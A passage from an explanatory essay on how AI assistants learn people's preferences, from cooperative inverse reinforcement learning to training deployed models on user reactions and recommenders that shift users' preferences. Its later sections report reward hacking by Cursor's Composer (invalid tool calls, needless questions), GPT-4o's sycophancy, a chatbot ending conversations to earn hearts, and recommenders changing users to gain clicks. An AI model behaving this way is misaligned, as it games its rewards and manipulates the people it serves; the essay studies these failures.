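P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × average intended reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the designer's maps).

This is the exponential choice model again, with reward functions as the options and β as the designer's reliability. Bayes' rule then gives each possible intended reward a probability. The normalising constant is hard to compute because it covers every reward function Alice might have written, and each one requires solving a planning problem. One approximation uses a random sample of these functions. In another, the robot works out the best behaviour for the written function on Alice's maps, treats this behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and runs maximum-entropy IRL.

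Suppose the travel assistant's designer tried "find the cheapest flight" only on short routes where every flight took two hours. Ranking by fare works equally well there whether an hour is worth nothing or €10, so the instruction leaves the odds between the two where they were. The choice between flight A (€90, 19 hours) and flight C (€110, 3 hours) then looks like this at even odds:

| Flight | Reward if hours are worth nothing | Reward if an hour is worth €10 | Average | Worst case |
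|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −90 | −280 | −185 | −280 |
| C | −110 | −140 | −125 | −140 |

Flight C has both the best average and the best worst case. If there were only a 5% chance that hours mattered, A would be €12 better on average, but C would still have the better worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case because maximising the average amounts to planning with a single reward function and ignores how uncertain the robot is. Their robot samples plausible reward functions and chooses the path whose lowest reward under any of them is highest.

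Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. If the assistant measures every flight against A, then A scores 0 under both hypotheses and C scores −20 or +140. C's worst case is now lower than A's, so the cautious assistant books A, which involves a night in the airport. In an early comparison of reference points, the average behaviour on the designer's maps worked best. For the travel assistant, the equivalent would be a typical trip on the short routes.

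Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated grid worlds where 5% of the squares were lava. With a separate indicator for each type of terrain, their robot reliably avoided the lava. When two sensors that had always agreed on Alice's maps began to disagree, it headed for a target that both recognised. In harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 noisy readings per square. It still avoided lava if Alice had fitted her rewards to the raw readings. If she had first built a classifier for dirt, grass and targets, every method did much worse, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. Alice was simulated throughout, so the experiments don't show how well the likelihood describes real designers.

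Caution also has a drawback, because the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even something good like the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. A cautious travel assistant might never book a new sleeper train, even if it were cheap and comfortable. The paper suggests that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key.

### Teaching an assistant that is watching

Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is.

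"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models a robot learning a human's preferences as a game, an early version of the assistance game that Russell uses to formalise his principles. At the start, chance draws a state of the world and a reward parameter θ from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. In each round, the human and the robot both see the current state, act, and observe each other's actions. Both earn R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ), and the world moves to its next state. Because they share one reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without a designer adding either as a goal. The paper proves that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ.

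A small example shows why the human should teach the robot. They make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

| What she makes | Her output is worth | The robot's response | The robot's output is worth | Total |
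|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Making two staples is best if she ignores the robot, but the robot then concludes that she strongly prefers staples. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 herself but gains 4.1 from the robot. The total value is 92 × (1 − θ) if she makes two staples and 51 if she makes one of each, so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

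The researchers then simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. In the first half, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid. In the second, the robot inferred her reward function by maximum-entropy IRL and acted on it alone, starting from a random square. An "expert" human went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A "teacher" chose a path whose features resembled those the robot would expect from someone with her true reward function, even if she earned less reward along the way. In the paper's illustration, this path visited both rewarding areas. Teaching gave significantly better results on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true function.

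Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be moderately reliable. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish between reward functions with the same best path.

These simulated teachers knew exactly how the robot learned, whereas a traveller rarely knows how her booking assistant learns. She may still pay a few euros extra for a later flight so that it stops suggesting early ones. Waiting can also be a useful signal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up from 2018, describes a cooking game in which the human sometimes does best to wait, because picking up an ingredient would probably mislead the robot about the recipe.

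### Booking or asking

An assistant can also ask the user about her preferences. Suppose a new traveller needs a flight, and the assistant thinks she is equally likely to care only about price or to care about travel time as well. The early flight is cheap but has a long connection. The table scores each action by how much it benefits her, and asking a question lowers the score by 1 for the time it takes and the annoyance it causes.

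| Action | Only price matters | Hours matter | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the early flight | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Book the later flight | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Ask, then book the better one | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 |

Asking is best, by 8 to 6. Before the assistant can ask, she books a flight for another trip herself and picks a later one. The assistant believes that she would do this with probability 0.1 if only price mattered and 0.7 if hours mattered. The odds therefore move to seven to one, and the probability that hours matter rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5%. The averages become

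- early flight: 0.125 × 10 − 0.875 × 20 = −16.25
- later flight: 0.125 × 4 + 0.875 × 8 = 7.5
- asking: 0.125 × 10 + 0.875 × 8 − 1 = 7.25.

The assistant should now book the later flight without asking. It still has a one-in-eight chance of booking the wrong flight, but the penalty for that mistake is only 6. Asking would therefore reduce the expected penalty for a wrong booking by 0.75, which is less than the penalty for asking.

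The same reasoning gives the assistant two thresholds. It can book the later flight without asking once it is more than 5/6 (83%) sure that hours matter. Wrongly booking the early flight means a loss of 28, so the assistant needs to be more than 27/28 (96%) sure that only price matters before booking that flight without asking. With a single threshold for both flights, it would ask too often before booking later flights or too rarely before booking early ones.

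These figures assume that she answers correctly. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking at even odds is worth 6.3 instead of 8, barely more than booking the later flight. The assistant can also let her correct its choice instead of asking first. If it puts the later flight on hold and tells her, and switching to the early one reduces the value to her by 1.5, she ends up with 8.5 if only price matters and 8 if hours matter, an average of 8.25. This is better than asking because she has to act only if she wants the other flight, but she must notice the message before the hold becomes a purchase.

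### Combining a person's actions with her answers

The assistant can learn from a traveller's actions and her comments on its suggestions in the same calculation, much as Jeon and colleagues combined different kinds of behaviour. Candon, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), using a robot that passed ingredients to a person making pizzas. The robot had information on which toppings each pizza needed, but not on how the person preferred to work, such as putting on the cheese before the sauce or keeping only one ingredient on the table at a time.

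Each action the person took counted as a choice over the others she could have taken. She could also press a button to approve or reject the robot's last action. In the table, error is the distance between the estimated and true preference weights.

| Evidence | Error in simulation | Error with 21 people | Robot actions that went against people's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.005 | 47% |
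| Actions only | 0.24 | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.849 | 36% |

The clear gain in simulation was smaller with real people, and the differences in error between kinds of evidence were not statistically significant for them (p = 0.07). Actions alone led to slightly fewer conflicts than actions and button presses together. The simulated people pressed a button after every robot action over ten pizzas, while the participants made three pizzas and pressed a button only when they chose to. The participants had also picked their preferences from a list, so the researchers knew what the robot should learn. The study supports using people's actions when they give little explicit feedback, but it doesn't establish how much the buttons add.

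### How a wrong likelihood misleads

The 0.1 and 0.7 in the flight example are assumptions, and the assistant's confidence depends on them. They imply that she would choose an early flight 90% of the time if only price mattered and 30% of the time if hours mattered. Suppose she has made four bookings, all for early flights. Each booking triples the odds in favour of price, so an assistant that started at even odds becomes 98.8% sure that only price matters. It expects 9.6 from booking the early flight and 9.0 from asking, so it books that flight without asking.

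But her employer's rules required the cheapest fare on all four trips, so she would have booked the early flights whatever she preferred. The assistant can learn nothing about her preference from the bookings, so the odds are still even, and booking the early flight is worth −5 on average, compared with 8 for asking. The wrong likelihood also makes the assistant too confident to ask her, when asking could have exposed the error.

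A designer can reduce this risk by including the alternative explanation in the model. Suppose the assistant initially assigns a 10% probability to some outside rule dictating her bookings. After four early flights, it assigns a 13% probability to hours mattering, and asking scores higher than booking the early flight (8.7 against 6.0). The designer only has to know that such rules exist and doesn't have to know about this employer.

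An incorrect estimate of people's reliability can have the opposite effect. In one of the pizza simulations, people pressed the buttons perfectly, but the robot treated the presses as close to random. With buttons alone, its error was 0.44, the highest of any condition in that comparison. An assistant with this fault would keep asking travellers questions they had already answered.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case in which a wrong likelihood leaves a person unable to correct the robot at all. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot doesn't know which of two shapes she wants. The next block must go at the side for the first shape, but can go at the side or on top for the second. The robot assumes that she builds efficiently and chooses at random between equally good moves. She wants the first shape, but the robot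 initially gives it a probability of only 30%. When she places a block at the side, that probability rises only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%, so the robot completes the second shape. If she had placed the block on top, the robot would have been even surer of the second shape.

The robot avoids this trap if it assumes that she is choosing her moves to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, where its meaning is clear, so if she puts it at the side, she must want the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning is enough for optimal play. The assumption can be wrong, since someone who wants the second shape may well put the block at the side if she isn't thinking about the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier concerns about this, but argue that the robot is at least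 easier to steer.

### How far the approach scales

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled them up to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant helps by placing and breaking blocks. Each correct change adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

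PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, failed at this task. Early in training most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. One neural network predicts the planned block at each location, the person's next action, the value of the situation and promising moves for the assistant. A search program uses these predictions to simulate the results of each move, as AlphaZero does in chess. With a simulated builder, the assistant trained by AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158, while the best version of PPO built 7%.

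The simulated builder had to resemble real people. Builders trained purely to maximise reward finished 99% or more of a house in ten minutes, whereas people finished 80%. Builders that only imitated recordings of people made small mistakes that accumulated, and the best of them finished 41%. Builders that combined imitation with planning finished 75% and generally produced the best assistants, using only 18 recorded sessions from five people.

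Laidlaw and colleagues then compared assistants in a study with human participants, who rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. With its help, participants needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other excess blocks. However, the experimenters gave participants the plan, so there was always a right answer, which may not be true of a traveller's preferences. The researchers also left full training on human feedback out of the comparison and left language models to future work.

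Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply the ask-or-act calculation to language models in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their method, REVOIR, has a model propose several things the user might mean and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. For each possible question, it simulates the user's answer, updates the weights and estimates the value of the best resulting action. It asks only if the improvement over acting without asking exceeds the penalty for asking.

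In a simulated household-cooking test, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences when the model saw examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, a version that only tried to reduce uncertainty answered about as well but asked more questions, because learning something about the user doesn't always change what the assistant should do. When users could correct an answer afterwards, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Other language models asked fewer questions the longer they could reason, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to compose an answer.

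All the users in these tests were language models. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because it leads to another. The answer to "Is this trip for work?" may not change the booking by itself, but it may lead to "Does your employer require the cheapest fare?"

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play a game repeatedly while the human's preferences change. With ten possible preferences and five actions each, the pair has about 30 billion joint strategies. The paper's algorithms avoid searching them all and guarantee that, over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed joint strategy would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless a widely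 held conjecture about computation is false, though particular games may be much easier. The guarantee also requires that the assistant sees the true reward after each round and that the human follows a prescribed learning algorithm, and a travel service can't count on either.

Some researchers avoid inferring a reward function. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase the user's ability to make the changes she wants and to leave important decisions to her. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. A travel assistant built this way might hold both flights and let the traveller choose. This would work well while holds are free, but if they cost money, the assistant would again need to estimate which flight she probably wants.

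## Training a deployed system on its users' reactions

A company with enough users can assign rewards directly to their reactions, such as 1 for an accepted suggestion and 0 for an ignored one, and train its model to maximise those rewards. It then doesn't need to find a reward function that explains the users' behaviour. This makes the behaviour itself the training objective, which Russell objected to in social media.

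Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains two of its products this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a loop with six steps:

1. The company releases a version of the model, called a checkpoint.
2. The editor logs how users respond to it.
3. A data pipeline converts those responses into rewards.
4. A training program adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
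5. The team runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, in case it has become worse in some unexpected way.
6. If the results are good, the company releases the new checkpoint and the loop starts again.

The main attraction is realism, because Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately but simulating the programmer is much harder. But the loop needs a huge number of reactions. Cursor's smaller product handles over 400 million requests a day, while a travel service with a million customers who each book three flights a year would get only about 700 bookings in two hours.

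Cursor's results are a vendor's own unaudited figures. Its posts give no sample sizes or margins of error.

### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing Tab. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody could predict what she will do next, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

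Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how rewards can teach this. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive exactly when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises reward makes a suggestion only above that threshold. Rewards of 1 − t and −t would set the threshold at any other value t. The model learns from users' reactions how likely they are to accept a suggestion, but the company chooses t. With a threshold of 25%, one useful suggestion makes up for three unwanted ones. Cursor's real reward also depends on a suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

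A simpler approach is to leave the model alone and filter its output. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, scored each situation from 11 features and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor preferred to change the model itself, using a *policy gradient* method. If π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes suggestion a in situation s, the direction that raises the average reward fastest is

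the average of ∇ log π(a | s) × R(s, a).

The average must be taken over the current model's suggestions, because training can go wrong with older data. Suppose, as an invented example, that travellers accept the travel assistant's offer A 45% of the time and its offer B 35% of the time. Under Tab's rewards, A averages 0.20 and B averages 0.10. The older data comes from a period when the assistant made each offer half the time, but after some training it makes offer A 90% of the time. In the simplest two-option model, each A in the older data now pushes the assistant towards A by 0.1 times its reward, and each B pushes it towards B by 0.9 times its reward.

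| Data | Push towards A | Push towards B | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh (90% A, 10% B) | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.018 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.009 | 0.009 towards A |
| Old (50% A, 50% B) | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.010 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.045 | 0.035 towards B |

The old data would push the assistant towards the worse offer. Weights like those used to correct for position bias could fix the average, but they become large and unstable as the difference between the two versions of the model grows. Old logs also contain no reactions to suggestions that only the new model makes. Cursor therefore released new checkpoints throughout the day and needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect the data for the next step.

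The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same requests, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and users mainly gained fewer interruptions. Because the reward was based on acceptance, the higher acceptance rate shows that the training worked as intended, but it is weaker evidence that programmers got better code.

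The open-source project RLinf tried to reproduce Cursor's method. Its *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an editor plugin that logs a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The team didn't have enough real users, so it had a language model score the suggestions. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but this doesn't confirm Cursor's results, because the scores weren't based on programmers' reactions.

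### Composer and two loopholes in its rewards

Cursor's other product, Composer, carries out longer programming tasks, such as editing files and running commands. By March 2026, Cursor could complete the whole loop for Composer in about five hours. In A/B tests, which compare versions on separate groups of users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The first measure is the most persuasive because an edit that stays in the code has passed a longer test than one judged by a single keystroke. In August 2026, Cursor still said it was releasing improved checkpoints several times a day.

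Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. It often has to call a tool, for example to read a file, and Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer started making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't receive a negative reward. Invalid calls weren't rewarded either, but penalties for failed attempts make those attempts less likely, and other actions must then become more likely because the probabilities of all actions add up to one. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem, but they fixed it by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

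Composer could also exploit the reward by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward, asking was never worse than making a risky edit, even when the request was clear. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. The team noticed the change because they were monitoring that share, and they revised the reward function until the share stabilised. In the earlier booking example, the assistant lost 1 point for asking, which kept it from asking every time it was slightly unsure. Composer's reward seems to have lacked a large enough penalty for asking.

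Jackson and colleagues argue that such loopholes are a greater risk with live training, but also harder to exploit for long, because real users notice when they don't get what they need. They add that if the reward captures what users want, earning more of it makes the model better by definition, but that condition is hard to meet. Users who received a broken tool call were presumably dissatisfied, but the pipeline discarded their reactions. Users may also react favourably to something that is bad for them.

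### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not report how much the ratings contributed.

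A calculation shows how an extra reward could have this effect. Suppose a traveller is pleased with her plan to change planes in 35 minutes. A frank warning scores 8 on the primary reward and 5 on predicted user feedback (thumbs up or down), while enthusiastic agreement scores 6 and 9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the warning wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4 and the scores stay the same, agreement wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the warning is the better answer.

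OpenAI's standard pre-release tests found no problems, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that users liked because it was sycophantic.

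The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the A/B tests looked good.

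Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are explicit feedback, so the episode is evidence about clicks, edits and purchases only by analogy. The analogy is closest for reactions that, like a rating, take little effort and reflect how the user feels at that moment, and weaker for an edit she keeps for a week.

### A measured trade-off at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot add by holding a finger on a message. They call this signal implicit, though a heart is more like a thumbs-up than a purchase. They varied the weight on users' approval while keeping the other weights fixed.

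Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get one, counting every message without a heart as a negative example. They then trained three versions of a chatbot on weighted rewards for helpfulness (0.7), safety (0.3) and predicted hearts, and compared them in a live test with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
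|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The larger gain is only about 280 extra hearts per million responses. The 95% range for the smaller gain is roughly 1% to 19%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The two chatbots trained on hearts began to end conversations themselves and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The one with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both chatbots also became more cheerful in tone. A travel assistant trained this way might cheerfully end the conversation before it had booked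 the trip.

The reward model's average score predicted changes in the rate of hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The evidence that hearts indicate helpful answers was weaker. People who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later, but someone who already likes a chatbot may do both. The reward model also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this bias. They suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, but did not test this.

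### Learning from complaints and corrections

More detailed reactions can show what a program should change. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used logged ChatGPT conversations in which 26.5% of users' messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise. They had a model rewrite each criticised answer using the user's comment, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original.

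A language-model judge compared the results with ChatGPT's original answers. The untrained model won 32.5% of comparisons. It won 46.3% after training on rewrites made without the users' comments and 52.0% after training on rewrites made with them, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what users had said. In a separate comparison, training gained 23.4 points when a reward model removed poor examples, but only 2.5 points without this filtering. Because the data was fixed, the study didn't test continued learning from reactions to the model's own latest version, though Jin and colleagues expect major gains from that.

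The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) applied the idea to 125,528 sessions between a company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labelled 76.6% of the engineers' replies neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The team chose not to train a reward model on these labels, because a stronger assistant would tend to exploit the gap between such a model and what users want.

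Instead, it trained the assistant to be more likely to produce the passages users approved, to be less likely to produce those they rejected, and to imitate the neutral ones. The assistant then solved 59.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 54.2% when it was trained to imitate everything. Simply leaving out the rejected passages lowered the average score on three such benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because an attempt that ends badly still contains many sensible steps. These benchmark scores don't show whether the engineers preferred the new assistant.

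In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a model without rewards. After a programmer finishes with a piece of code, their system at Tencent Cloud trains the model to produce the version she kept. Over five months, acceptance of its suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Users outside the company accepted 37.6% of the new model's suggestions, compared with 25.0% for a model trained without this data. A model trained by imitation has no score to inflate, but it can still learn bad habits. When the training data contained too many examples in which the programmer added nothing, the model became reluctant to suggest anything. Dong and colleagues also warn that the final version may be a quick workaround. Similarly, an assistant trained on the bookings travellers keep would learn from poor ones kept only because changing them was a nuisance.

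### What to watch during training

The failures above left traces in measures other than the reward.

| Measure | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each type of action | One type steadily replaces another | Composer's questions replaced edits |
| Share of examples the pipeline discards | It rises on difficult tasks | Composer's broken tool calls |
| Frequency of common phrases | A phrase spreads to places where it doesn't belong | "Bye" in Meta's chatbot |
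| Scores for goals outside the new reward | They fall as the reward rises | Helpfulness in Meta's chatbot |
| Comments from expert testers | They conflict with favourable figures | GPT-4o |

Some problems need their own tests. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists tests for ambiguous requests, questions where the model should avoid editing, following instructions, code quality and handling interruptions. While training Composer 2 on simulated tasks, the team noticed that the model had started leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, and added rewards to correct such habits. Checking only the final result can miss how a model reached it. When the Qwen Team trained models on automated software tests, it added checks on task quality and on the models' individual steps, and the share of problems solved by exploiting shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%.

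As in the earlier trial of two reward functions, an A/B test should measure an outcome that the reward doesn't use, such as rebookings. The team should examine the results separately for different groups of users, because a model that learns to manipulate a few susceptible people may barely change the average.

Frequent releases need a fixed point of comparison. Suppose the team accepts any checkpoint whose helpfulness is no more than 0.5% below the previous one's. At five hours per release, helpfulness could fall by almost 10% over 20 releases, or about four days, without any release failing the check. The team should therefore also compare each checkpoint with a version from before the training began, and keep a small random group of users on that version. It should decide in advance which results will trigger a return to an earlier checkpoint, and practise making the switch. OpenAI's full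 rollback took about a day, long enough for a five-hour loop to release four more checkpoints.

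## Detecting when the system changes the users it learns from

The methods described so far assume that a user's preferences stay the same while a program measures them. But the options the travel assistant shows can change what users want, and a program that maximises clicks may get more clicks by changing their preferences.

Suppose the assistant's feed shows a traveller ten items a month, either all destination guides or all flash sales. At first she clicks five in ten guides and two in ten sales. A month of flash sales gets her into the habit of bargain hunting, and from then on she clicks nine in ten sales and one in ten guides. A month of guides does not change how often she clicks either.

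| First month | Second month | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Guides | Guides | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Guides | Sales | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Sales | Guides | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Sales | Sales | 2 + 9 = 11 |

A program that maximises each month's clicks separately shows guides throughout, while one that maximises the total shows sales, because it loses three clicks in the first month and gains four in the second. The second program needs only data showing that this sequence gets more clicks, not a concept of persuasion. The result is *induced preference change*, a change in users' preferences caused by the system that learns from them. Anyone who fitted a reward function to the second month's log would correctly conclude that the traveller now loves flash sales.

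### Training methods that reward changing the user

A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that one way to make users more predictable is to change who they are, as when inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away.

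Designers can try to remove the incentive by training a program to maximise only its immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues built very small problems to test whether this works. In one, a program plays each round against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round, so a program that ignored the future would never cooperate. Simple training methods passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs trained this way often cooperated, because the selection favoured those benefiting from their own earlier moves. Q-learning, a standard method, failed the test in three of five runs even without such selection.

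A company could introduce the same kind of selection by accident. If a team tries twenty versions of a feed and keeps those with the most clicks after a month, it favours versions that changed their users in the first few weeks, even if it trained each one to maximise only the next click.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each program to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another program benefited from any change it had made. This mostly worked in the small problems but not in a simulated news service. In that simulation, showing an article raised readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training made the news recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests more. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, it changed those interests more than ordinary training did at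 the same accuracy. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so the result shows that a training method can amplify them, but not how large they are on a real service.

### Forecasting the change before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict how a new recommender would change its users before anyone used it. They trained a neural network on logs of past recommendations and choices to estimate a user's preferences at each step. To forecast a new recommender's effect, the network simulates the user's choice from the recommender's first list, adds that choice to her history, updates its estimate of her preferences and repeats the process with the next list.

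Some drift in preferences is harmless, so the forecast needs a baseline. The team used two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would develop if she saw random recommendations. They then trained a recommender to choose items that would engage the user under her current preferences and under each of the two baselines, with all three weighted equally.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
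|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but users with their original preferences would have found no value in its items. Using all three measures reduced engagement by about 30%. The other two columns improved partly because training rewarded them. A more informative result is that a recommender trained only on the network's simulated users scored almost as well in total (15.5) as one trained on the "real" users (16.1).

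Those "real" users were also simulated, and the researchers designed them so that a long-term recommender would do better by shifting their preferences. The method also needs a known choice model, which may be misspecified. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

### Which of a person's preferences should count

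Even with a perfect forecast, the designer wouldn't know which changes to prevent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process so that the user's reward function can change along with the state of the world. They write the reward function as R_θ, where θ covers anything that affects her judgement, including beliefs and moods. An action can change θ, and the same action can earn different rewards under different values of θ, so "maximise her reward" has no definite meaning until someone decides which θ to use.

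In the feed example, we can score each plan by how many items the traveller would click with a given set of preferences.

| Preferences used | Guides in both months | Sales in both months |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has in each month | 10 | 11 |
| Her final ones | 10 | 18 |
| Her initial ones | 10 | 4 |

Her initial preferences favour the guides. But if she had started as a bargain hunter, a system that serves her initial preferences would keep her one, even if she later wanted to stop. Such a system can also push people into lives they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial preferences urges him to become one and keeps urging him on after he has come to hate it.

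Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Current preferences at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final preferences | Permits any influence that people end up approving of |
| Initial preferences | Locks in old preferences, and can still lead people somewhere they dislike |
| Preferences people would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on them, and can still reward influence |
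| Current preferences, with all influence forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The next step only | Makes the system less capable, and can still reward influence |
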